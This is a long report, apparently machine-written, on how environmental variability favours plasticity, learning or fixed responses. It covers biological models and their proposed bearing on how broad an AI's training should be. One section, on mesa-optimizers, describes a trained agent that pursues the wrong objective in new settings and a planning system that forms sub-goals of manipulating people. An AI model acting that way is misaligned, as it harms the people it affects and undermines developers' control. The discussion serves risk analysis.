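# Environmental variability, the evolution of flexible intelligence, and the breadth of AI training

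## The biological question and its use in thinking about AI training

Biologists have long asked why some animals can solve problems their ancestors never met, while others rely on fixed, inherited responses. Some answers point to the environment. Natural selection may favour flexible behaviour where conditions change a great deal and fixed responses where they stay the same. Some AI researchers have borrowed this idea to ask how wide a range of tasks a system must train on before it acquires a general ability to bring about outcomes, rather than separate rules for separate tasks.

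Insects that breed in water are a clear example of a fixed response. Light reflected from water is polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one plane. Shallow water is the main natural source of such light, according to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, so for most of history it was a good sign of a place to lay eggs. Asphalt also polarises light. On lit bridges, the lamps draw insects up from the river, and they then lay their eggs on the road. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* treats this as an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that once led to good choices now leads to harmful ones. The remedy in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* is a row of smaller lamps above the water to keep the mayflies there. This works around the fixed response, so the insects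 don't need to learn anything.

Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013), in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, gave ten Goffin's cockatoos a baited box with five interlocking locks. One bird opened it with no demonstration and all five locks in place, within five sessions of up to 20 minutes each. Five others opened it after watching another bird or encountering the locks a few at a time. When the experimenters changed the order of the locks or how they worked, the birds adjusted in most of the tests. Wild sulphur-crested cockatoos in western Sydney also operate twist-handle drinking fountains, though only 41% of observed attempts succeed, according to *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population*. The habit seems to have spread as a local tradition, so many of the Sydney birds may have learned it from others rather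 than working it out alone.

### Fixed, plastic and flexible

The insects' attraction to polarised light is a fixed adaptation, meaning a trait or behaviour that is set by inheritance (or, in a machine, by training) and does not adjust to the conditions an individual meets. Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype, a particular set of genes, to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. It does not require a brain. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) give the example of the water flea *Daphnia* in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*. A flea that detects chemicals from predators grows a protective helmet and a tail spine, while a genetically identical flea that detects none develops the ordinary shape.

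Learning is plasticity in which an individual's behaviour changes through its own experience. Flexible problem-solving is more demanding because it requires finding effective behaviour in situations for which neither selection nor training supplied a specific response. The water flea does not do this, since selection shaped both of its body forms. *Food quality influences behavioural flexibility and cognition in wild house mice* points out that even flexible behaviour need not involve resource-intensive cognition. Evidence that variable environments favour plasticity therefore does not by itself show that they favour problem-solving.

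A population can also cope with change even if none of its individuals are flexible. In adaptive tracking, its inherited traits change over generations as conditions change. In bet-hedging, a lineage has lower average success in exchange for less variation in success across conditions. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) describe two forms of bet-hedging in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*. Every individual may have the same intermediate trait, which is tolerable in all conditions but rarely ideal, or one genotype may produce a mixture of types so that some suit whatever conditions occur.

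### How environments vary

For this question, biologists use "environmental variability" to mean differences in conditions across time or place that change which behaviour or trait does best. If temperature varies widely but the same coat is best for an animal throughout, the variation does not select for a coat that changes with temperature.

The effects of variation across places and variation over time do not simply add up. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* modelled organisms that could move to a new site between development and selection. The two kinds of variation together favoured quite extreme plasticity, even though changes over time add uncertainty, which would be expected to make plasticity less useful here. Plasticity worked as a form of bet-hedging, because plastic lineages produced more varied offspring, some of which did well somewhere.

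Whether an environment changes quickly or slowly depends on how long the organism lives, so Botero and colleagues measure the speed of change as the number of generations in one environmental cycle. A ten-year cycle spans well over a hundred generations of fruit flies but only a fraction of one elephant's life. A fly population could evolve in step with the cycle, while each elephant has to live through all of it.

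Predictability is how well a cue available to an organism or agent indicates the conditions it will face. Day length is a good cue to the season but a poor one to next week's storms. Predictability differs from regularity, as simulations by Botero and colleagues show. Virtual organisms had to match their insulation to the temperature. When temperature varied at random without a cue, the populations evolved a fixed level of insulation suited to the average. When it varied just as randomly but a perfect cue preceded each change, they evolved plasticity, adjusting their insulation to the cue. When temperature instead changed in regular, rapid cycles, plasticity again evolved only where individuals could anticipate the change.

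Environments also differ in how many distinct conditions they contain and how far apart those conditions are. One very hot day and one very cold day may demand more of an animal than twenty slightly different mild days. *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms* notes that the benefit of plasticity depends on both how far an organism can shift and how quickly.

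How variable an environment is depends on which kind of variation is measured. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* describes bird habitats along two axes, which separate harsh regions with cold winters from mild regions where conditions differ a lot from year to year. Either kind of region could count as more variable. A claim that variability favours intelligence therefore needs to specify which kind, or almost any result can be made to fit it.

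### Three biological ideas

The palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts, who directs the Smithsonian Institution's Human Origins Program, proposed the variability selection hypothesis, which holds that large environmental swings favoured adaptability in hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) over adaptation to any one habitat. In the 2016 interview *Climate and human evolution*, he contrasted it with the older savanna hypothesis, in which a long drying trend in Africa pushed early humans to adapt to grassland. He also stressed that adaptability evolves in populations over many generations, through genes that permit flexible responses, not within one animal's lifetime.

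According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behaviour protects animals against environmental change. Biologists usually test this with relative brain size, or brain size compared with what is expected for an animal's body size. As *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* describes it, the hypothesis predicts that animals in variable and unpredictable habitats have larger brains relative to body size, despite the energy that brains use. This energy use also supports a rival prediction. In the expensive-brain framework, which *Geographic Variation in Organ Size in a Toad (Duttaphrynus melanostictus)* contrasts with the cognitive buffer hypothesis, food shortages in a fluctuating environment lead to smaller brains.

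Ecologists distinguish specialists, species that do well in a narrow range of conditions, from generalists, which cope with a wide range. Potts compares two African baboons. The giant *Theropithecus* ate grass and died out, while *Papio* eats nearly anything and survives. Generalists need not be clever, though, since a broad diet may depend as much on teeth and gut as on learning.

### The question about AI training

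A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The usual method is gradient descent, a long series of small changes that each slightly improve performance on the training tasks. Developers often reward an outcome, such as winning a game, without specifying how the system should reach it. The system might learn task-specific heuristics, which are rules that work only on a limited class of tasks. Or it might learn general steering, the ability to bring about outcomes in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. The two can look identical on the training tasks, so researchers test whether an ability transfers by using held-out tasks, which they keep out of training.

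Training breadth is the number of tasks or environments a system trains on, together with how much they differ. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that it should matter in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. In a narrow domain, he said, "you can memorize a bunch of heuristics", or store all the necessary information in the weights. Long time horizons, a wide range of environments or scarce data require something that is not just memorised and can "get more out of less". Breadth is one of three pressures in Ngo's account, and the other two might apply even to a system trained on a narrow set of tasks. He offered this as an intuition and cited no experiment. He also doubted that explicit reasoning differs fundamentally from pattern matching. If it doesn't, heuristics and general steering may be the ends of a range,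 with most real systems somewhere between.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had already expressed a similar argument as a small formula in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They were interested in mesa-optimizers, their term for trained networks that themselves search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network.

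Suppose there are N environments and each needs a completely different policy, that is, a different way of choosing actions. Training has a total budget P of "optimization power", measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the space of candidate policies. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of that budget. The rest goes on tuning behaviour directly and has to be shared among the N environments, whereas the network can apply its own search in full wherever it happens to be. The optimisation available in each environment is then

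(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Say one more bit of search costs five bits of the budget. With two environments, each loses 2.5 bits of tuning to gain one bit of search, which is a bad trade. With ten environments each loses only half a bit, and search wins.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and its conclusion depends mostly on two of them. The first is that each environment needs its own tuning. If one rule works in many environments, the tuning is divided among fewer cases, and heuristics stay competitive at higher N. The second is that N can be counted. They concede that this is hard, because it is unclear whether an environment with constant large features and random details contains more "instances" than one with two sharply different categories. Biologists have the same difficulty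 in defining how variable an environment is. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case in which breadth is unnecessary. Listing every turn through one long maze takes a longer description than a general method for solving mazes, so training that strongly favours short descriptions might produce a maze-solver from a single maze.

There is a gap between this argument and general steering, because search is an internal process and steering is a behavior. A held-out test can detect steering without establishing whether the network searches.

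The answer matters for risk because a system may use an ability that carries over to new situations to pursue the wrong objective there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate skilfully to the red objects. An agent that had learned only habits specific to the training mazes would be more likely to fail to navigate at all. Ngo worried that a system that can plan by forming sub-goals for any outcome can also form sub-goals that involve manipulating people, and he thought an exception for humans would become harder to maintain as the ability grew. If breadth produces general steering, developers could lower the risk by training many narrow systems instead of a broad one, an option that Hubinger and colleagues raise. That precaution gives less protection if narrow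 training can produce general steering too.

### The proposed correspondence

To use evidence from biology here, one has to decide what in training stands for what in evolution. The usual proposal runs as follows.

| In evolution | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection over generations | Updates to the weights |
| One lifetime | One episode (a single run at a task) or one context window (the text a language model can take in at once) |
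| Environmental cues | Observations, including examples in a prompt |
| Plasticity and learning during life | Adjustment within an episode or prompt, with the weights unchanged |
| The energy cost of a brain | Limits on the network's capacity or on its computation |

Two groups have run experiments that cover most of this table. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) use meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to each new one. A slow outer process changes the weights across all the tasks, on what they call an evolutionary timescale. A fast inner process lets the agent adapt during one "lifetime". Ku and colleagues apply the same scheme to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They define a cue as reliable if a single prompt is enough to identify the task, and an environment as stable if the task stays the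 same from one prompt to the next.

Both the scheme and its individual rows are tentative. Ku and colleagues claim only that the functions are similar, not that the mechanisms are equivalent. Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison with evolution evocative and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Ngo told Filan that gradient descent has properties of both evolution and learning within one brain, which would blur the first row's distinction between a species' history and an individual's experience.

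The row on costs looks weakest. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that limiting a network's size favours search, because a search procedure is a compact substitute for a long list of rules, while penalising computation at run time favours heuristics prepared in advance. Both constraints might stand in for the energy a brain uses, yet they would have opposite effects. Ku and colleagues also found a case where transformers did not follow the evolutionary prediction that organisms lose a form of plasticity that is a burden to maintain once they no longer need it. In a character-labelling task with perfectly reliable prompts, their transformers kept using the prompt even when the labels never changed. They suggest that maintaining the ability to use the prompt may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorising the labels may have been too hard to learn.

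The proposal does at least make testable predictions. Lange and Sprekeler single out the diversity of the tasks, the time it takes to learn the best strategy for one of them, and the time the agent has. If the biological view is right, diversity alone should not produce flexibility. An agent trained on very many tasks should still settle on a fixed rule if its observations do not reveal which task it faces, or if its episodes end before it can use what it has learned.

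## Mathematical models of when flexibility beats a fixed response

The idea that variety alone does not produce flexibility comes largely from mathematical models of evolution. These models compare fixed traits, plasticity and learning by how well each would spread through a population over many generations. The result can depend on how a model averages good and bad generations.

### Why a bad generation counts for so much

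Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares an individual that has two offspring, each of which has two more, with an individual that has three offspring, each of which has only one. Both family lines average two offspring per generation, but the first ends with four grandchildren and the second with three. Because reproduction multiplies across generations, the right average is the geometric mean, the constant number of offspring per generation that would give the same total. For the second line, it is the square root of 3, or about 1.73.

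When fluctuations are small, the geometric mean is roughly

μ − σ²/2μ

where μ is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean and σ² is the variance. A lineage can therefore gain by giving up some average success if its success becomes steadier. This is how *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines bet-hedging: a strategy that raises the geometric mean of a genotype's fitness while lowering the arithmetic mean. (Fitness here means reproductive success.)

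Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, revisit an example with two habitats. In the safe habitat, a population shrinks by 2% every generation. In the rich one, it has a two-in-three chance of growing by 20% and a one-in-three chance of shrinking by 30%. Arithmetic mean fitness is highest if all the offspring go to the rich habitat. Geometric mean fitness is highest if about 85% go there and the rest go to the safe habitat, even though a population living only in the safe habitat would slowly die out.

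All this assumes that bad luck strikes a whole lineage at once, as a drought does. If a falling branch kills one plant, its relatives are unaffected. When individuals' fortunes are independent, good and bad outcomes largely cancel within each generation, and the lineage grows at the arithmetic mean. An expression in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (2022) covers the cases in between. Selection tends to favour the genotype with the larger value of

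m − ρσ²/2m

where m is the mean and ρ is the correlation between the fortunes of different individuals. With ρ at 1 this is the approximate geometric mean, and with ρ at 0 only the arithmetic mean remains. Fire can push ρ either way, depending on whether it burns everything or only patches.

Frank warns that the slogan "natural selection maximises geometric mean fitness" misleads as often as it helps. Lineages compete for limited resources, so the success of each depends on the others, and rare types lose less from their own fluctuations than common ones do. In his simplest case of change over time, the type with the higher geometric mean is more likely to take over, but not certain to. Okabe and colleagues kept the geometric mean at 0.95 in simulated populations of 100 individuals and still found that the chance of surviving 100 generations varied with the size of the fluctuations. *Rapid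 evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* reports that in very large, rapidly adapting populations, mutations that trade success in one state for success in another can spread more readily than mutations with equal benefits in both, even when their geometric means are the same. When conditions change for a whole population at once, the geometric mean is still a reasonable first guess about which strategy wins in the long run.

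### Levins on specialists and generalists

In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species is not a generalist. Environments vary everywhere, and a generalist can use more of them. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, the survival of specialists implied that breadth must also have a disadvantage, and Levins set out to find when the benefits outweigh it.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, plots every possible phenotype (an organism's actual form or behaviour) as a point on a graph, with its fitness in environment 1 on one axis and its fitness in environment 2 on the other. These points make up the fitness set. The outer edge of the set shows how much success in one environment an organism must give up to do better in the other.

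If the two environments are similar compared with what one individual can tolerate, the edge bulges outwards and an intermediate type does fairly well in both. If they are very different, the edge curves inwards and an intermediate type does badly in both. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, call the first case a weak trade-off and the second a strong trade-off.

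The outcome also depends on how an organism encounters the two environments. In a fine-grained environment, each individual meets many small patches of both kinds during its life, so their effects average out. If a share p of the patches are of kind 1, and W1 and W2 are the two fitnesses, then overall fitness is

pW1 + (1 − p)W2

In a coarse-grained environment, each individual spends the relevant part of its life in just one of the two. For Levins this meant uncertainty, and selection then favours the type with the highest geometric mean,

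W1^p × W2^(1−p)

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give a different, safer rule for which mean to use. The geometric mean applies when the environment changes for the whole population at once. If a parent's young instead scatter at random among small patches, each lives in only one kind of patch, but they land independently of one another, so the lineage still grows at the arithmetic mean.

Levins found that a single intermediate type does best when the trade-off is weak. When the trade-off is strong, variation across places favours specialists in the more common habitat, while variation over time favours a mixture of specialists. Variety alone therefore does not favour breadth. Levins wrote that "certain but diverse environments lead to specialization", whereas uncertainty leads species to use a wider range of conditions.

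Levins knew that his models were unrealistic, so he looked for results that held across several models with different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Another model replaced the two environments with a continuous range and gave each population a fixed total of fitness to distribute over it. When conditions varied over time, the best population spread its fitness in proportion to how often each condition occurred.

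If the specialists in a mixture differ genetically, selection within the population can upset the mixture that would be best for the population as a whole. The argument for a mixture is more secure when a single genotype produces several forms at random. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues illustrate this with tadpoles in temporary ponds. A tadpole that waits longer to metamorphose becomes a larger and more successful frog, unless the pond dries up first. If wet and dry years come unpredictably and the best single age for metamorphosis is between 34 and 48 days, a frog does better to produce some tadpoles that change at 34 days and others that change at 48. If the best single age is between 32 and 34 days, the trade-off is weak and no mixture does better than that single age.

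Unlike Levins's generalists and mixtures, a plastic organism copes with variation by responding to it. Simulations in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* show that plasticity can evolve easily under ideal conditions. When individuals met ten environmental states in a lifetime and could adjust instantly with no loss of fitness, the population evolved the best response to every state in fewer than 3,000 generations. Real organisms give up some fitness to respond and sometimes misread environmental cues.

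### Three strategies compared

A small example shows how the fitness penalty for plasticity and the accuracy of cues matter. The numbers are invented and the arithmetic is this report's own. Each generation lives entirely in state A or entirely in state B. A fixed type suits A, while a tolerant generalist does moderately well in either state. A plastic type develops to match a cue that is right 90% of the time, with a fitness penalty of 0.1. Before the penalty, its fitness is 1 when it matches the state and 0.2 when it does not, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

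| Strategy | Score in state A | Score in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed type | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tolerant generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plastic type | 0.82 | 0.82 |

We can use an ordinary average for the plastic type's fitness because individuals misread the cue independently, so about a tenth of the lineage gets it wrong in every generation.

If B occurs in a share p of generations, the fixed type's geometric mean fitness is 0.2^p. This falls below the plastic type's 0.82 once B occurs in more than about 12% of generations. With the arithmetic mean, the threshold would be 22.5%. If the fitness penalty for plasticity is 0.2, the plastic type scores 0.72 and the geometric mean threshold rises to about 20%.

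The tolerant generalist needs no cue. It beats the fixed type when B occurs in more than about 32% of generations, but loses to the plastic type when the cue is accurate enough. At a cost of 0.1 and a cue accuracy of a, the plastic type scores 0.1 + 0.8a. If accuracy is below 62.5%, this is less than the generalist's score of 0.6, so the generalist does better than the plastic type however often the state changes.

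Suppose instead that the whole lineage misreads the cue together, perhaps because of an unusually warm winter. The lineage then scores 0.9 in nine generations out of ten and 0.1 in the other. Its geometric mean is about 0.72, so shared errors do as much harm as doubling the cost.

Frequent change also does little to favor plasticity when the penalty for a mismatch is small. If a mismatched type scored 0.8 instead of 0.2, the plastic type would score 0.88. It would then never beat the better of two specialists, one suited to A and the other equally well suited to B. Even if the states alternated every generation, each specialist would have a geometric mean of about 0.89.

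The size of these costs in nature is unclear. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* reports that biologists have searched hard for costs of plasticity and rarely found them, yet adaptive plasticity is less common than expected if it were free. The paper suggests that poor information may explain this better than costs do. An organism often has to develop before it meets the conditions that will test it, and those conditions may have changed by then. In the example, this would make the cue less accurate without changing the cost.

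### When learning pays

A plastic organism of this kind receives its cue before it acts, whereas a learner has to gather information from its own experience and makes mistakes early on. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens proposed a model of learning that accounted for when in an animal's life the environment changes. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

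Suppose a bird can eat red or blue berries, but only one colour is nourishing. If that colour has been red for thousands of generations, a chick that hatches preferring red eats well from its first meal, while a chick that has to learn wastes meals on blue berries. If the nourishing colour often changes from one generation to the next, the inherited preference is wrong about as often as it is right, and the chick that can learn has the advantage.

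Change within a lifetime, by contrast, makes learning less useful. If the good colour stays the same throughout the bird's life, a few early tastes can guide thousands of later meals. If it switches at random every day, the bird can't use yesterday's taste to choose today's berries. The learner still loses something by sampling, but chooses no better than a bird that always eats red.

Both effects come from how long conditions last. If conditions persist across generations, an inherited preference is reliable and learning is unnecessary. Learning is worthwhile when conditions persist within a lifetime, because experience is then reliable. An environment can therefore change too little or too much for learning to be worthwhile. A single measure of variability that combined the two timescales could not predict which of these was the case. Later experiments on fruit flies tested this directly.

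How much regularity a learner needs depends on how fast it learns. Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, modelled foragers in an environment that alternates between two seasons, each with its own mix of two foods. Each forager inherits an aptitude a between 0 and 1. A high value means skill with food 0, and a low value means skill with food 1. Learning lets the forager shift its skill by up to δ in either direction, and both slow learning and short seasons reduce δ. Fitness is

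α·min(1, a + δ)^q + (1 − α)·min(1, 1 − a + δ)^q − cδ

where α is the share of food 0, c is the cost of plasticity, and q sets how skill translates into success. When q is above 1, a forager that is half skilled at both foods finds less than a specialist would.

Under those conditions, simulated foragers that could not learn split into two groups of specialists. As δ rises, the best inherited aptitude moves from the extremes towards the middle, which it reaches when δ is 0.5. A forager born there can become fully skilled at either food. Learners in the simulations did evolve intermediate aptitudes. Learning changed which inherited aptitude was best because a forager born with a strong bias towards one food would have had more to learn when the season changed.

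### Speed and predictability together

Most models cover only one or two of the ways a population can cope with change. The simulations by Botero and colleagues let all the main ones evolve together and varied both how fast the environment changes and how well a cue reveals what is coming. The temperature at time t was

E = A·sin(2πt/LR) + B·ε

The first term is a regular cycle and the second, ε, is random noise. A and B set their weights. L is the lifespan, set to five time steps, and R is the number of generations in one cycle. When R is 1, an individual lives through a whole cycle. When R is 1,000, conditions are almost constant within a lifetime but differ between distant generations.

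Before each change in temperature, individuals received a cue whose accuracy depended on predictability, P. The cue equalled the coming temperature at P = 1 and was unrelated to it at P = 0. Seven genes controlled an individual's insulation. They set its baseline level, whether and how strongly it responded to the cue, and whether it kept adjusting after development or stayed fixed for life. They also let one genotype produce either of two types at random.

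An individual's payoff fell as the mismatch between its insulation and the temperature built up over its life. Being able to develop in response to the cue reduced the payoff by 0.02, and each later adjustment reduced it by another 0.01. These reductions were small compared with what plasticity could gain in this model. A perfect match throughout life would give a payoff of 1 before the reductions, while the paper's formula gives only about 0.46 for an individual with fixed, average insulation when the cycle lasts one generation.

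Botero and colleagues used the regular cycle without noise to run 100 simulations for each combination of R and P, each with 5,000 individuals and 50,000 generations. Four kinds of response evolved, mostly in separate regions of the R and P parameter space.

| Response that evolved | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Reversible plasticity (adjustment throughout life) | Fast change, good cue |
| Irreversible plasticity (adjustment during development only) | Slower change, good cue |
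| Bet-hedging | Fast change, poor cue |
| Adaptive tracking | Slow change, poor cue |

As cycles lengthened, irreversible plasticity replaced reversible plasticity, because temperature changed less within a lifetime and the benefit of later adjustments no longer outweighed the fitness lost in making them. When the cue was less reliable, this switch happened at shorter cycles because more adjustments were mistakes. When the cue was unreliable and temperature changed slowly, mutations in baseline insulation could spread fast enough to track the temperature, though with a lag.

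The form of bet-hedging that evolved depended on the length of the cycle. When each individual lived through the whole cycle, populations evolved a single intermediate level of insulation. When a cycle lasted about three generations, each individual lived through only part of it, and genotypes evolved to produce a mixture of heavily and lightly insulated offspring.

The boundaries between regions were sharp. Away from them, nearly all runs with the same settings ended with the same response, but near a boundary identical settings could produce different ones. To test the effect of crossing a boundary, Botero and colleagues let population size vary and changed the environment after the populations had evolved. In one test with a cycle of one generation, they lowered P from 0.3 to 0.2. The difference in the cues was barely visible on a graph, but the populations had crossed from the region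 of reversible plasticity into that of bet-hedging. Their numbers fell at once and most died out, because adapting required changes in almost all of a population's genes and few populations acquired them in time. Much larger changes to the environment did less harm if the same kind of response still worked afterwards.

A P of 0.3 represents a better cue than the number suggests, partly because of how the model defines P. The paper describes P as the correlation between cue and temperature, but under its formula for generating cues, the correlation in the one-generation cycle works out to about 0.67 when P is 0.3 and about 0.47 when P is 0.2. Plasticity therefore needed a moderately good cue even though its fitness penalties were small. When Botero and colleagues doubled either penalty, plasticity needed an even better cue.

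Their most useful finding for claims about variability and intelligence is that whether organisms could anticipate changes in temperature mattered more than whether those changes were regular or random. Judging whether conditions favoured plasticity therefore requires knowing what the organism could detect in advance, as well as how much conditions fluctuated.

The finding is limited because the simulated organisms had no memory. They could respond to the current cue but could not notice that warm and cold periods alternated. A regular cycle gives useful information to an animal that can remember and has time to use what it learns, which is why regularity matters in Stephens's model but hardly matters here.

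The speed of environmental change still affects which kind of response evolves. Botero and colleagues suggest that mammals, including hominins, responded to slow drying in East Africa by adaptive tracking. The African climate cycles lasted about 20,000 years each, or hundreds of hominin generations.

Kronholm (2022), in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, later used the same cycle and kind of cue, but let parents chemically mark their genes according to the conditions they had met. Offspring inherited these marks and could use them before they could read any cue themselves. This ability evolved when cues were reliable, the ability reduced fitness only slightly, and the environment changed at an intermediate rate. When the environment changed very fast, the parents' information was already out of date. The benefit was always smaller than that of plasticity within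 a generation.

### Learning from others

Animals can also learn by copying others (social learning) or by finding things out for themselves (individual learning). From the 1980s, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled how these two kinds of learning compete with each other and with inherited behaviour when the environment changes.

Copying takes little effort, but the copied behaviour may be out of date. Laland (2004) compares individual learners to producers of information and social learners to scroungers. When copiers are rare, most of the animals they copy have recently tested the environment for themselves, so copying works well. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy each other and the value of copying falls.

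A simplified version of this argument, with invented numbers, shows how the rate of environmental change affects whether copying can spread. Suppose the right behaviour gives a benefit of 1 and finding it for oneself reduces that benefit by 0.2, so an individual learner gets 0.8. Between one generation and the next, the environment changes with probability u, making all existing behaviour useless. A rare copier imitates an individual learner from the previous generation and gets 1 − u on average. Copying can therefore spread only if u is below 0.2, or less than one change every five generations on average.

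If the environment changes once in 20 generations on average, copying spreads until about four-fifths of the population are copiers. By then so much of their information is second-hand that they too score 0.8, and the population does no better on average than it did when everyone learned individually. This result, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers pointed out in 1988, suggests that simple copying can be common without making a population better adapted. Later theorists have looked at more selective ways of combining copying with individual learning.

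Inherited behaviour takes even less effort than copying, since nobody has to learn it, but selection may take many generations to replace a response that no longer works. A copier needs only one individual to have learned the new behaviour since the last change. The models of Boyd and Richerson and their successors therefore suggest that, roughly, slow change favours genetic adaptation, intermediate rates favour social learning, and fast change favours individual learning. The boundaries depend on how much effort learning takes and how accurate it is.

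Kronholm's parental marks fit the same order, although they involve no behaviour. Information from the previous generation is worth having if conditions usually last longer than a generation but change too soon for genetic evolution to keep up. If conditions change faster than an individual can learn, learning stops being worthwhile, by Stephens's argument.

### What the models leave out

These models explain when a population should evolve a response to its surroundings, but most of the responses are very simple. Botero and colleagues simulate plasticity as a linear relationship between one cue and one trait. They suggest that cognitive ability may be another example of reversible plasticity, and they cite studies in which short-term, moderately predictable variation appears to have driven its evolution. But the model applies equally well to a coat that thickens as the days shorten, and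 it includes no mechanism by which plasticity in one trait would lead to general intelligence.

The conditions in the models also recur. In the regular cycles, temperature always moves between the same two extremes, so selection has many chances to shape the response to each level. The simulated organisms therefore rarely face the unfamiliar situations that call for flexible problem-solving. The change in P comes closest to such a situation, and plasticity was a handicap there because populations that had evolved to rely on a cue collapsed when it became less reliable.

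Models of learning go a little further, since the learner does not know in advance which behaviour is best, but it still chooses from options the modeller has listed, such as two foods or a right and a wrong behaviour. A cockatoo that works out how to open an unfamiliar lock has to discover the options itself. Social learning can be just as limited. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, analyse it as a family of heuristics, simple strategies for getting useful information from other animals.

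Another limitation of the models of plasticity is that they assign a fitness penalty for adjusting a single trait, whereas one brain can guide feeding, nesting and escape from predators. The benefits of a larger brain might easily outweigh its fitness penalty when all of these vary, even if variation in any one of them might be too slight. A model that tested this would need many traits that could either evolve separate responses or share a single capacity to learn.

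## Simulated agents that evolve or are trained to learn

The models in the previous section start with a learner and are used to work out whether it would spread. A neural network may or may not become a learner, because its weights can hold either a fixed habit or a procedure for learning from experience. Lange and Sprekeler used such networks to study when training across many tasks produces a learner. Their main task is simple enough that they could also calculate the best possible behaviour and compare the networks with it.

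### A choice between two arms

The task is a two-armed bandit, in which the agent pulls one of two arms on each turn and receives a reward. One arm always gives 0, and the other gives rewards that vary around a mean, μ. This mean stays the same throughout an agent's life but is drawn anew for each life from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on −1, so an agent with no other information should stick to the arm that always gives 0.

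Lange and Sprekeler varied three quantities. The first is how much the risky arm's mean reward varies from life to life, which represents the diversity of environments. When this variation is small, the risky arm is nearly always worse, and when it is very large, the risky arm is better in almost half of all lives. The second is the noise in the rewards within a life, which represents the difficulty of the task, because a noisier arm takes more pulls to judge. The third is the number of pulls, T, which is the agent's lifetime.

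Suppose the agent tries the risky arm n times and then commits to whichever arm seems better. Its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

Here μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after the trial pulls, p(μ̂ > 0) is the chance that this estimate is positive, and E is the average over all the lives the agent might have. Each trial pull earns −1 on average, which gives the −n. On each of the remaining T − n pulls, the agent earns μ on average if it has picked the risky arm and 0 otherwise. The estimate combines the trial rewards with the prior expectation of −1, and noisier rewards move it less from −1. The best amount of exploration is the n that makes the total largest.

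Lange and Sprekeler do not work through the case without noise, but it follows from their formula and can be done by hand. One pull then reveals μ exactly, and on every later pull the agent earns μ or 0, whichever is larger. A trial pull is worthwhile when

(T − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)] > 1

If the spread is σ, E[max(μ, 0)] equals σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ), where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. Solving for σ gives the smallest spread at which the agent should try the risky arm.

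| Pulls in a lifetime | Spread needed | Lives in which the risky arm is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 39% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.7% |

An agent with 100 pulls left should try the risky arm even if the trial will be wasted about 96% of the time. A longer life makes up for less diversity, but with diminishing returns. Going from 10 pulls to 100 nearly halves the spread needed, while going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by less than a third.

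Noise can make learning not worthwhile even when environments are just as diverse. With 100 pulls and a spread of 0.8, a noise-free trial pull reduces reward by 1, but the information adds about 4 on average. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the information from one trial pull adds only about 0.4, because a single noisy result is weak evidence. Two trial pulls add about 1.2 and three add about 1.7, still less than the 2 and 3 lost by making them. Four or more can't be worthwhile either, because even perfect knowledge would add only about 4.

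Across all their settings, Lange and Sprekeler found two regimes separated by a sharp boundary, similar to those between kinds of response in the simulations by Botero and colleagues. The agent should explore and learn in one regime and always take the safe arm in the other, either because the risky arm is so rarely better or because the agent could not find out in time to benefit. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviour should include responses too complex to learn within a lifetime, as well as those that always work.

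### What the trained networks did

Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next. At each step, a network received its last action, its last reward and a measure of how much of its life had passed. Training adjusted the weights over 30,000 lives but kept them fixed within each life, so a network could learn about the risky arm during a life only by storing information in its activity.

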